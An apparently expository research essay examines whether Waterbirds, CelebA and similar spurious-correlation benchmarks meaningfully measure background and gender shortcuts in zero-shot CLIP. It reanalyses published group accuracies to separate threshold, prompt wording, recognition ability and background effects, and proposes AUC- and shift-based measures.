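# Do Waterbirds, CelebA and similar benchmarks test the shortcuts that CLIP learned from the web?

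## What do these benchmarks test, and why might they not suit CLIP?

Waterbirds and CelebA are image datasets that researchers use to measure whether a computer vision model relies on misleading cues, such as the scenery behind an animal. OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. It learned to match images with captions from 400 million examples on the web, and other groups have since trained many similar models that are also called CLIP. Papers on CLIP's reliability routinely report its scores on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, these tests are older than CLIP, and their designers made them for classifiers that learn one task from one labelled dataset with a known misleading cue. They may not be able to detect the cues a model has learned from the web.

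### Spurious features, shortcuts and groups

A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with a label in the training data but does not define it. Boats mostly appear on water, for example, but a boat on a trailer is still a boat, so water is a spurious feature. A spurious feature becomes a shortcut when a model uses it to make predictions, but a model does not necessarily use every spurious feature in its training data.

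In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, pictures of baby pacifiers often include a baby. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, found that a CLIP model recognised pacifiers less accurately when there was no baby in the picture. They add that such a drop does not always point to a spurious feature. A model may do worse on taxis that are not yellow, for example, but yellow is arguably part of what people mean by a taxi. Somebody has to decide which cues are legitimate, and the designers of Waterbirds and CelebA decided this beforehand.

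Ordinary accuracy is a poor detector of shortcuts. If 95 of every 100 test images show the usual pairing of cue and label, a model that looks only at the cue scores 95%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore measured accuracy separately for each group, meaning the images that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Two labels and two values make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, define the same quantity as an error rate, the highest in any group. Written as an accuracy, it is

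$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups, $n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$, $y_i$ is the true label of image $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction. The term $\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A model with accuracies of 99%, 97%, 92% and 40% on its four groups has a worst-group accuracy of 40%, whatever its average accuracy.

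### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues assembled Waterbirds from two existing datasets. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of bird photographs with species labels and masks that mark which pixels belong to the bird. A bird counts as a waterbird if it is a seabird, such as an albatross, gull or puffin, or a waterfowl, such as a mallard or grebe. Every other bird is a landbird. The researchers used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph, then pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a dataset of scenes. The background is the spurious feature, and it shows either water (an ocean or natural lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest).

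In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The researchers balanced these sets because otherwise they would have had too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy reliably. When they report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set to undo the balancing.

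CelebA is a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender, which the dataset records as a single attribute, male or not. The correlation between hair color and gender was already in the photographs, so it didn't have to be created by pasting images together.

Sagawa and colleagues report that the smallest group in the Waterbirds training set is 56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 images, and the smallest in CelebA is 1,387 blond men, out of 162,770. *ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for coping with spurious features without group labels, lists the sizes of all the groups in its supplement.

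| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,480 |
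| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 180 |

Waterbirds and CelebA contain quite different correlations. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right label for 95% of the training images. In CelebA, the rule "women are blond and men are not" would be right for only 55%, because most of the women are not blond either. Gender does predict hair color well for men, about 98% of whom are not blond, compared with 76% of the women. The CelebA test set also has only 180 blond men, so when they are the worst group, a single photograph changes worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Later datasets such as UrbanCars, which combines two deliberately added cues, follow the Waterbirds design.

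To see how the correlations affect a model, Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on each dataset in the standard way, by minimising average error. Average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Yet the same networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, even the smallest.

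In the 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues explain this gap by arguing that a large network can rely on the cue for the big groups and memorise the few exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new images. One of the 2019 experiments fits this explanation well. When the researchers stopped training early, before the network had fitted the exceptions, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 6.7% while the average stayed at 93.8%. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on the worst group and 95% on average.

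The 2020 paper also used artificial data to find out when large models fail in this way. The size of the majority groups in the training set mattered, as did how informative the spurious feature was compared with the features that define the label. When the groups were equal in size, making the model larger no longer hurt the worst group. So the failure that Waterbirds and CelebA were meant to expose depends on the make-up of the training set.

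### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP learned from images paired with text, without a fixed set of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues compiled a list of 500,000 search queries, built mainly from words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They then collected images from the internet whose accompanying text included one of the queries, up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query.

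The model has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that CLIP scales to length one. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $N$ image-text pairs. Radford and colleagues used 32,768.
2. Compute the embeddings of all the images and all the texts.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Of the $N^2$ scores, $N$ belong to real pairs and the rest to mismatched ones.
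4. Adjust both encoders so that the real pairs score higher and the mismatched pairs lower.

With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, the quantity that training minimises is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}} \right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text $i$. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly these probabilities favour the highest score.

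Under this formula, any property of an image that helps to pick out its caption from 32,767 others lowers the loss, whether that property belongs to the bird or to the water behind it. If captions that mention gulls mostly come with pictures of the sea, the sea is useful evidence, and the model may learn a shortcut. But captions sometimes mention the background too, as in "a gull on a rooftop", and that could teach the model to distinguish the bird from its background. We can't tell from the formula alone which of these happens.

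Once trained, CLIP can sort images into classes without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, for example "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". The text encoder computes an embedding for each prompt, the image encoder computes one for the image, and the prediction is the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image. For two classes this comes down to one comparison. If $v$ is the embedding of the image and $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the embeddings of the two prompts, CLIP predicts "waterbird" whenever

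$$v \cdot (t_w - t_l) > 0$$

The classifier therefore depends on the wording of the prompts. Radford and colleagues found that putting the class name into the phrase "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points compared with the name alone, and that combining 80 different prompts added another 3.5 points. Class names can also be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine. A network trained on Waterbirds doesn't have this problem, because its two classes are just numbers and it learns what they stand for from the examples. CLIP has to learn what "waterbird" means from the images that appeared with that word, and with "water", on the web.

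### LAION and its filter

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most attempts to reproduce or extend CLIP use open datasets instead, most commonly LAION, a family of image-text datasets from an organisation of the same name.

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built *LAION-400M* from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted the images that had an alt-text, a short description for readers who cannot see the picture. They dropped texts of fewer than five characters, images smaller than 5 kilobytes, and duplicates. Then they used OpenAI's CLIP to compute the similarity between each image and its text, and kept the 413 million pairs that scored at least 0.3, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples.

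Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) applied a similar procedure on a larger scale in *LAION-5B*, with a similarity threshold of 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for all others. The filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, of which the 2.32 billion English pairs form LAION-2B. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the same step in DataComp, a later dataset, where the filter keeps the top 30% of pairs by CLIP similarity.

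So an existing CLIP model helped determine which data later CLIP models were trained on. If OpenAI's model relied on the sea to recognise gulls, it would have given photos of gulls in car parks lower similarity to their captions, and some of those photos would have fallen below the threshold. The filter could make a correlation stronger in LAION than it is on the web, but how often this happens would have to be measured.

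LAION is useful for research on shortcuts because outsiders can search it. Its releases include image addresses, texts and search indices, so anyone can look for gulls on land or for a particular test photograph. People outside OpenAI have to rely on indirect evidence about its training data.

### Where the benchmarks and CLIP part ways

Waterbirds works as an experiment because the researchers put a known correlation into the training split. They train a model on that split and then test it on groups where the correlation breaks, such as waterbirds on land. If the model does badly on those groups, the training split is the natural explanation. Zero-shot CLIP isn't trained on the split, so that explanation doesn't apply to it.

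*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) shows this. It compares methods on two versions of Waterbirds, one with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background in the training set and one with 100%, where no training bird appears on the "wrong" background. The 100% comparison omits two methods that retrain a network's last layer, because they are known to fail without examples from the minority groups. CLIP's zero-shot scores are identical for both versions because they don't depend on the training set.

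The usual evidence that these benchmarks are sound also comes from models trained on the benchmarks' own data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) proposes that a valid benchmark must, among other things, cause a conventionally trained model to do much worse on some groups than on others. Waterbirds and CelebA meet this criterion. The standard deviation of accuracy across groups is about 13 percentage points for Waterbirds and 24 for CelebA, against less than 1 for ImageNetBG, a test of backgrounds that fails the criterion. Meeting it is good evidence that a benchmark can compare training methods, which is what Bell and colleagues were interested in, but it isn't evidence about a model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark's data.

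Worst-group accuracy on the two datasets has nonetheless become the standard measure for zero-shot CLIP. *SAGE* (2025), a method for choosing better prompts, uses it as the primary robustness metric, and *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) still uses it. *SegDebias* (2025) introduces Waterbirds by noting the tiny share of waterbirds on land in the training set, but then evaluates CLIP in a setting where that share has no effect.

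Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that most existing tests target the spurious features of ImageNet models, while CLIP's would come from data such as LAION. ImageNet models are classifiers trained with labels on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Wang, Lin and colleagues built their own benchmark, CounterAnimal, from a CLIP model's errors. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) study language models that accept images. They write in *SpurLens* that CelebA and Waterbirds "fail to challenge" such models in a zero-shot setting because the benchmarks were designed for classifiers trained end to end.

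The objection is serious, but it does not make the scores meaningless. Real waterbirds spend much of their time on water, and photographers take pictures of them there, so CLIP may have learned from the web much the same correlation that Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built into Waterbirds. If so, the test images could still detect it. Whether they do depends on three questions that a single worst-group score does not separate.

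The correlations in Waterbirds and CelebA are not estimates of those in web data such as LAION. Waterbirds places 95% of its training birds on matching backgrounds by design, and the CelebA figures describe one set of celebrity photographs. CLIP also learns correlations between images and words, so it matters what people write under a picture of a gull and whether they ever use the word "waterbird".

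A correlation might be present in the data and still have little influence on CLIP's predictions. Low worst-group accuracy is weak evidence by itself that CLIP uses the correlation, because groups can differ in ways other than the cue, as Sagawa and colleagues pointed out in 2020. For example, a CLIP model that classified nearly every bird as a landbird would have very low worst-group accuracy even if backgrounds had no effect on its predictions. Papers disagree about whether CLIP uses the correlation between gender and hair colour in CelebA. Yang and colleagues report that models trained the way CLIP is did not learn it, whereas *SegDebias* cites earlier work in which CLIP often relies on gendered facial features to predict hair colour.

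**Were the test images in CLIP's training data?** With an ordinary classifier, researchers decide which images to use for training and which to hold back for testing. CLIP's training data came from the open web and may include test images or near copies of them. Wang and colleagues give this problem, called contamination, as a reason to distrust CLIP's good results on older benchmarks. Waterbirds is an unusual case because its test images are composites. Even if the training data contains none of these composites, it may contain the original bird photographs, with their natural backgrounds and perhaps the species names in the captions.

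## What does worst-group accuracy measure when CLIP never saw the biased training data?

When a network trained on Waterbirds does badly on its worst group, the cause is almost certainly the training set, which taught it both the labels and the misleading pairing of birds with backgrounds. The result is also easy to reproduce. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 60% accuracy on the rare groups with standard training, as Sagawa and colleagues did.

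Zero-shot CLIP learned neither the labels nor the pairing of birds with backgrounds from this dataset. Its worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish between four possible causes of poor performance on waterbirds on land. CLIP may rely on the background, fail to connect the word "landbird" with the birds the designers had in mind, lean toward one of the two answers whatever the picture shows, or be poor at recognising birds.

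### Where the four causes enter the score

With $v$ for the image and $t_w$ and $t_l$ for the two prompts, CLIP predicts "waterbird" when $v \cdot (t_w - t_l)$ is above zero. If $\bar{v}$ is the average embedding of all the test images, this score splits into two parts:

$$v \cdot (t_w - t_l) = \underbrace{\bar{v} \cdot (t_w - t_l)}_{\text{same for every image}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar{v}) \cdot (t_w - t_l)}_{\text{differs between images}}$$

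The left-hand part raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it works like a threshold. Training a classifier on Waterbirds fits this threshold to the labels. In zero-shot CLIP, the wording of the prompts sets the threshold, and nothing ensures that it falls midway between the scores of the two kinds of bird. If it doesn't, the model's predictions are biased toward one class.

The right-hand part contains the bird, the background and everything else in the picture. Let $m_{\text{water}}$ and $m_{\text{land}}$ be the average embeddings of the same kind of bird on the two backgrounds. The background then shifts the score by

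$$(m_{\text{water}} - m_{\text{land}}) \cdot (t_w - t_l)$$

on average. The prompts appear in this expression too. An image encoder can represent the background in detail without any effect on the prediction, provided that the difference between the two prompts has nothing to do with water and land. With the prompts "waterbird" and "landbird", that is unlikely, since the class names contain the names of the backgrounds. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, avoided this problem on UrbanCars, where the classes are "urban" and "country" cars. They wrote prompts with types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", so that the cue would not leak into the text.

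The class names are also ambiguous. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) follows Sagawa and colleagues in listing 43 species as waterbirds and 157 as landbirds. The landbirds include five kingfishers and two waterthrushes. Calling a kingfisher a waterbird is a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar category, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

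### Moving only the threshold

Ranasinghe and colleagues report accuracy for all four groups, which is unusual and makes it possible to estimate how much the threshold matters. In their tests, OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of waterbirds on land. For landbirds, it was correct on 90.5% of those on water and 99.1% of those on land. Worst-group accuracy is therefore 70.1%, the accuracy for waterbirds on land.

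Suppose that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution and that all four distributions have the same spread. Each accuracy then corresponds to a distance between the group's average score and the threshold, measured in standard deviations:

$$z_g = \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_g)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% gives a distance of 0, because half the scores fall on each side of the threshold, and 84% gives a distance of about 1. The distance is 0.53 for waterbirds on land and 1.31 for landbirds on water. The threshold is too close to the waterbirds, and moving it 0.39 standard deviations away from them makes both distances 0.92.

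| Group | Reported accuracy | Distance from threshold | Distance after the move | Accuracy after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 88.3% | 1.19 | 1.58 | 94.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 70.1% | 0.53 | 0.92 | 82.1% |
| Landbird on water | 90.5% | 1.31 | 0.92 | 82.1% |
| Landbird on land | 99.1% | 2.37 | 1.97 | 97.6% |

Using the best threshold raises worst-group accuracy from 70.1% to about 82%, but it doesn't change how much the model uses the background. A water background still raises the model's score by 0.66 standard deviations for waterbirds and by 1.06 for landbirds. Finding the best threshold takes labelled images, so 82% would not be a fair zero-shot result. It only shows how much the original accuracy depended on the position of the threshold.

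The same model can be used to roughly divide up the 30 points between 70.1% and a perfect score. Moving the threshold recovers about 12 points. If each kind of bird then scored midway between its two averages, as though the background had no effect, and the threshold were again halfway between waterbirds and landbirds, accuracy would be 91% in every group, a gain of another 9 points. The last 9 points are due to the difficulty of the task, since the scores of the two kinds of bird overlap. If the background effect is removed before the threshold is moved, the background accounts for about 10 points and the threshold for about 11. In either order, the background accounts for only about a third of the shortfall.

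These figures assume normal scores with equal spread, which fits the data only approximately. The estimate for landbirds on land is the least certain because it rests on about 20 errors among 2,255 images. Ranasinghe and colleagues also classified the images in an unusual way. They averaged the embeddings of the species names in each class, compared each average with every location in the image, and ignored the locations that looked most like background. An ordinary zero-shot test might well give different accuracies, but the same arithmetic would apply.

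They ran the same test on two models trained on far less data. One was a CLIP model that they trained themselves on 12 million image-caption pairs. The other, CLIPpy, learned from the same pairs but started from pretrained encoders instead of random ones. It also built its image embedding from the strongest response at any location, which was meant to help it tell objects from their surroundings. In the table below, the last two columns average over the two kinds of bird and the two backgrounds, and use the same normal model as before.

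| Model | Worst-group accuracy | With the best threshold | Shift caused by background | Distance between waterbirds and landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 70.1% | 82% | 0.86 | 2.70 |
| CLIP, 12 million pairs | 38.8% | 43% | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| CLIPpy, 12 million pairs | 74.9% | 78% | 0.11 | 1.62 |

The background shifts the scores of the two ordinary CLIP models by almost the same amount, but their worst-group accuracies are 31 points apart. OpenAI's model has the higher accuracy because it is far better at telling the birds apart. The background hardly affects CLIPpy's scores, yet its worst-group accuracy is only 5 points above that of OpenAI's CLIP, and with the best thresholds it would be lower. Their ranking by worst-group accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to how much these models rely on backgrounds.

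### The same encoder under different prompts

Ranasinghe and colleagues warn that their results "vary substantially" with the choice of prompts. Published baselines show how large the variation is. Several papers tested the same OpenAI encoders on Waterbirds without any method for reducing bias, and differed mainly in the text they gave the model. The encoders are two vision transformers, ViT-L/14 and the smaller ViT-B/32, and a ResNet-50 (RN50).

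Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, compared several templates and used the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images, "This is a picture of a [class_name]." *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), which introduces the debiasing method RoboShot, reports a plain baseline and one whose prompts also name the background, as in "waterbird with land background". *SAGE* compares a plain prompt with a template chosen at random and with the average over 80 templates. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, wrote a prompt for each bird species instead of using the two class names, then looked up whether the species that best matched the image is a waterbird.

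| Prompts | Source | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | RN50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names, template chosen on validation images | Zhang and Ré | 25.7% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Class names, plain baseline | *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* | 27.3% | 27.9% | – |
| Class names, plain baseline | *SAGE* | 27.6% | 27.5% | 41.0% |
| Class names, random template | *SAGE* | 39.6% | 34.2% | 45.8% |
| Class names, 80 templates | *SAGE* | 33.3% | 23.5% | 48.4% |
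| Class names with backgrounds | Zhang and Ré | 27.4% | – | 55.9% |
| Class names with backgrounds | *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* | 10.4% | 43.5% | – |
| Species names | Rubinstein and colleagues | 83.6% | – | 72.9% |

Worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 ranges from 10.4% to 83.6% with the same encoder and benchmark. Most of that range comes from replacing the class names with species names. This change removes the words "water" and "land" from most of the prompts, and the result no longer depends on whether CLIP has learned what a landbird is. It may also move the threshold, but the direction is hard to predict. For example, there are 157 landbird names and only 43 waterbird names, so a landbird name has more chances to be the best match. Rubinstein and colleagues don't report accuracies by group for this baseline, so we don't know how much each effect contributes.

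The ranking of the encoders also changes. ViT-B/32 beats ViT-L/14 by 21 points with Zhang and Ré's template, ties with it under the plain prompts in *SAGE*, and loses to it by 10 points with 80 templates. RN50 does better than ViT-L/14 in every comparison that uses the class names, but almost 11 points worse with species names. A researcher could use this table to argue that larger encoders are more robust or less robust.

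A further experiment by Zhang and Ré suggests that much of the trouble for ViT-L/14 comes from the class prompts. They kept CLIP's image embeddings fixed and trained a linear classifier on them, using the standard Waterbirds training set. With RN50, the classifier seems to have learned the shortcut built into that set, as expected, and worst-group accuracy fell from 36.6% to 7.9%. With ViT-L/14, it rose from 25.7% to 65.9%. The larger encoder's embeddings evidently contained the information needed to recognise waterbirds on land, but classifying with the two prompts used it poorly.

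The average accuracies limit how much of CLIP's low scores with class names a bad threshold can explain. In the plain baseline of *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32 have nearly identical worst-group accuracies, 27.3% and 27.9%, but their averages are 88.7% and 80.7%. If ViT-L/14 had recognised only 27.3% of waterbirds on each background, its average could not have exceeded 84%, even with every landbird correct. So the background must have changed its accuracy by at least 25 points for one kind of bird. This holds whether the average counts all test images equally or weights the groups by their share of the training set. The scores of ViT-B/32 don't require any background effect, because it could have recognised 27.9% of waterbirds and about 96% of landbirds on both backgrounds. Nearly equal worst-group accuracies can therefore come from very different behaviour.

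UrbanCars allows only a looser comparison. Its pictures show an urban or a country car, with a background and a second object, such as a cow, that may not match the car. Rubinstein and colleagues wrote prompts with the names of car models and report worst-group accuracies of 87.2% for ViT-L/14 and 64.8% for RN50. Sarridis and colleagues, whose prompts used six types of car, report 51.2% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, 29.6% for ViT-B/32, and an average of 48.7% over all the models trained on OpenAI's data. The two papers don't report scores for the same encoder, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the prompts. But when Sarridis and colleagues repeated their study of 194 models with 80 prompt templates, the rank correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero with that many models, to 0.19, which is distinguishable.

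### Does it measure SAGE's "multimodal spurious bias"?

*SAGE* is one of the few papers to define what the score is supposed to detect. Its starting point is that captions leave things out. Someone who posts a picture of a landbird in a forest may write only "a photo of a landbird". If most such pictures show land, CLIP may learn to match the caption with the land as well as the bird. The paper writes $u$ for the embedding of the class prompt, $v$ for the embedding of the image and $u_s$ for the missing piece of text, here "land background". A model has a multimodal spurious bias if

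$$p(v \mid u) \approx p(v \mid u, u_s) \quad \text{and} \quad p(u \mid v) \approx p(u \mid v, u_s)$$

According to *SAGE*, the conditions indicate that $p(u_s \mid u)$ and $p(u_s \mid v)$ are both close to 1, so the class name and the image each imply the background. Adding "land background" to the prompt or the image therefore makes no difference.

This definition is too weak because a model that ignores backgrounds also satisfies it. If the embeddings contained no trace of the scenery, adding the background would make no difference and both conditions would hold exactly, even though the model would be as robust to backgrounds as possible. The conditions follow from $p(u_s \mid u) \approx 1$ and $p(u_s \mid v) \approx 1$, but don't imply them. The definition is meant to capture the strong association between the text "landbird" and land in a biased model.

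The paper then argues that this bias pushes the model toward the wrong class. Take a waterbird on land, with $u_1$ for "landbird" and $u_2$ for "waterbird". The proof arrives at

$$\frac{p(u_1 \mid v)}{p(u_2 \mid v)} \approx \frac{p(u_s \mid u_1)\, p(u_1)}{p(u_2 \mid v)} > 1$$

The last step of the proof assumes that $p(u_2 \mid v)$, the probability of the correct class, is close to zero, which is nearly what the theorem is meant to prove. An earlier step assumes that the joint probability of the class text and the background doesn't depend on the image, which removes the bird from the calculation. The theorem gives a plausible account of the error's direction, but not of how often it occurs. In the test by Ranasinghe and colleagues, OpenAI's CLIP still classified 70.1% of waterbirds on land correctly.

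Worst-group accuracy is a poor measure of this association, even when the association is defined informally. The closest published measure is how much the background shifts the score. That shift is almost the same in OpenAI's CLIP and the CLIP model trained on 12 million pairs, but their worst-group accuracies are 70.1% and 38.8%. In CLIPpy the shift is about one-eighth as large, but worst-group accuracy is 74.9%, only 4.8 points higher than in OpenAI's CLIP. Worst-group accuracy also depends on a threshold and on how well the model recognises birds, and neither is part of the association's definition.

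*SAGE* uses its theory to choose prompts. For each image, it picks the template with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class similarity, on the grounds that a biased prompt brings the classes close together. With two classes, this difference is the absolute value of the score, so a confident mistake counts as much as a confident correct answer. The method raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 47.8% for ViT-L/14 and 46.0% for ViT-B/32, but for RN50 it reaches only 41.3%, less than a random template or the average of 80 templates. The gains may come from CLIP handling backgrounds better, or partly from a better threshold, and the reported average and worst-group accuracies are not enough to tell which.

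### Quantities that keep the causes apart

The simplest improvement is to report the accuracy of all four groups. If a model does badly on waterbirds on both backgrounds and well on landbirds on both, it is biased toward predicting "landbird". If it is less accurate on each kind of bird when the bird appears on the other's background, the background is affecting its predictions. Group accuracies would also help judge debiasing methods. RoboShot, for example, raises the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 27.3% to 45.2%, while average accuracy falls from 88.7% to 79.9%. Removing a shortcut could produce this pattern, but so could shifting the decision threshold toward "waterbird", which would classify more waterbirds correctly and fewer landbirds correctly.

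A more direct measure compares images of the same class with and without the cue. Hosseini and colleagues do this for language models that accept images. They ask whether an object is in the picture, and compute two gaps:

- The recognition gap is the share of correct "yes" answers when the object appears with the cue, minus the share when it appears without it.
- The hallucination gap is the share of false "yes" answers when the object is absent but the cue is present, minus the share when both are absent.

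In one of their examples, Llama-3.2 recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of unusual settings such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. A model that answers "yes" too readily will report absent hydrants in every kind of picture, so the difference between the two false-report rates isolates the effect of the street scene better than either rate alone.

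On Waterbirds, OpenAI's CLIP recognised waterbirds 18.2 percentage points more often on water than on land. It mistook 9.5% of landbirds on water for waterbirds, and 0.9% of those on land, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap is about twice as large for waterbirds because of the threshold, not because the background matters twice as much for them. At the best threshold, the gaps would be 12.2 points for waterbirds and 15.5 for landbirds. Accuracy gaps shrink when a group's accuracy is close to 100%, because the background can't raise it much further.

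Measures based on the scores themselves avoid this. One is the average shift in score between backgrounds for the same kind of bird, divided by the spread of scores within a group. Another is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen waterbird scores higher than a randomly chosen landbird. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the AUC. The informative comparison is between the AUC for pairs on the same background and the AUC for pairs with the waterbird on land and the landbird on water.

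| Model | AUC, same background | AUC, waterbird on land against landbird on water | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 97% | 90% | 7 points |
| CLIP, 12 million pairs | 65% | 41% | 24 points |
| CLIPpy, 12 million pairs | 87% | 86% | 2 points |

These values again come from the group accuracies and the normal model, but anyone with the raw scores could compute them without that assumption. The first column shows how well a model tells the birds apart, and the difference shows how much worse it does when the backgrounds conflict. For the CLIP model trained on 12 million pairs, a landbird on water usually gets a higher waterbird score than a waterbird on land, and no choice of threshold could fix that. The difference is larger for this model than for OpenAI's CLIP, even though the background shifts both models' scores equally, because the same shift has more effect when the birds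 are hard to distinguish. The shift is therefore worth reporting as well.

All of these measures still depend on the prompts, because each uses a score computed from $t_w - t_l$. Hosseini and colleagues average over three wordings of each question, which makes the result less arbitrary but hides how much it varies. In *SAGE*, worst-group accuracy for ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds ranges from 23.5% to 46.0% depending on how the templates are chosen. Papers could report the range across prompts and include at least one set of prompts that names the species and avoids the words "water" and "land" as far as possible.

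## Does CLIP use the bird backgrounds that Waterbirds tests?

The evidence suggests that CLIP uses the backgrounds. Removing the background from the test images, or traces of it from CLIP's embeddings, raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points. It is less clear how much of CLIP's low scores the background explains, because some of these changes also help in other ways, and the images and labels have other problems.

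There was good reason to expect backgrounds to affect CLIP, since the web should contain a natural version of the correlation in Waterbirds, though probably a weaker one. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have a water background, a ratio of 19 to 1. If the shares on the web were, say, 80% and 10%, the ratio would be 8 to 1. The land scenes also differ, because real waterbirds on land mostly stand on beaches, rocks and lawns, while the land backgrounds in Waterbirds are bamboo and broadleaf forests, where people rarely photograph gulls.

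To measure the web correlation directly, someone would have to find the LAION images whose captions name a given species, then count how many show water and how many of the captions mention water. The studies below test CLIP's behaviour instead, so the strength of the correlation in its training data remains an assumption.

### Classifying the bird alone

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting the bird out of the picture. Their method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), requires no further training of CLIP:

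1. A segmentation model divides the image into masks, one for each object or region.
2. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image to a square around the object and enlarges the result to the original size.
3. CLIP classifies each of these pictures separately, here with prompts that name bird species.
4. OCCAM picks the mask that seems most likely to show the main object and keeps the prediction for that mask.

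Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.6% to 96.0% for ViT-L/14 and from 72.9% to 92.5% for ResNet-50. However, these results depend on knowing the true label, because in step 4 OCCAM chose the mask for which CLIP gave that label the highest probability. It could therefore choose a patch of water over the bird if CLIP gave the true label a higher probability for the patch. Rubinstein and colleagues present this version as a way to measure what good masks could achieve, and for ViT-L/14 they compared it with other ways of choosing the mask.

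| How OCCAM chooses the mask | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mask, original image | 83.6% |
| CLIP's highest probability for any class | 78.6% |
| Uncertainty of five CLIP models | 86.8% |
| CLIP's highest probability for the true class | 96.0% |
| The true mask of the bird | 96.7% |

The last row is the most informative because a true mask shows where the bird is but not what kind of bird it is, so the gain of 13 points can't come from the label. The researchers also checked 100 images and found that the label-based choice had picked something other than the bird in only 5. Without the label or the true mask, most of the gain disappears. Choosing the most confident prediction does worse than leaving the image alone, perhaps because CLIP sometimes makes very confident predictions from a piece of scenery.

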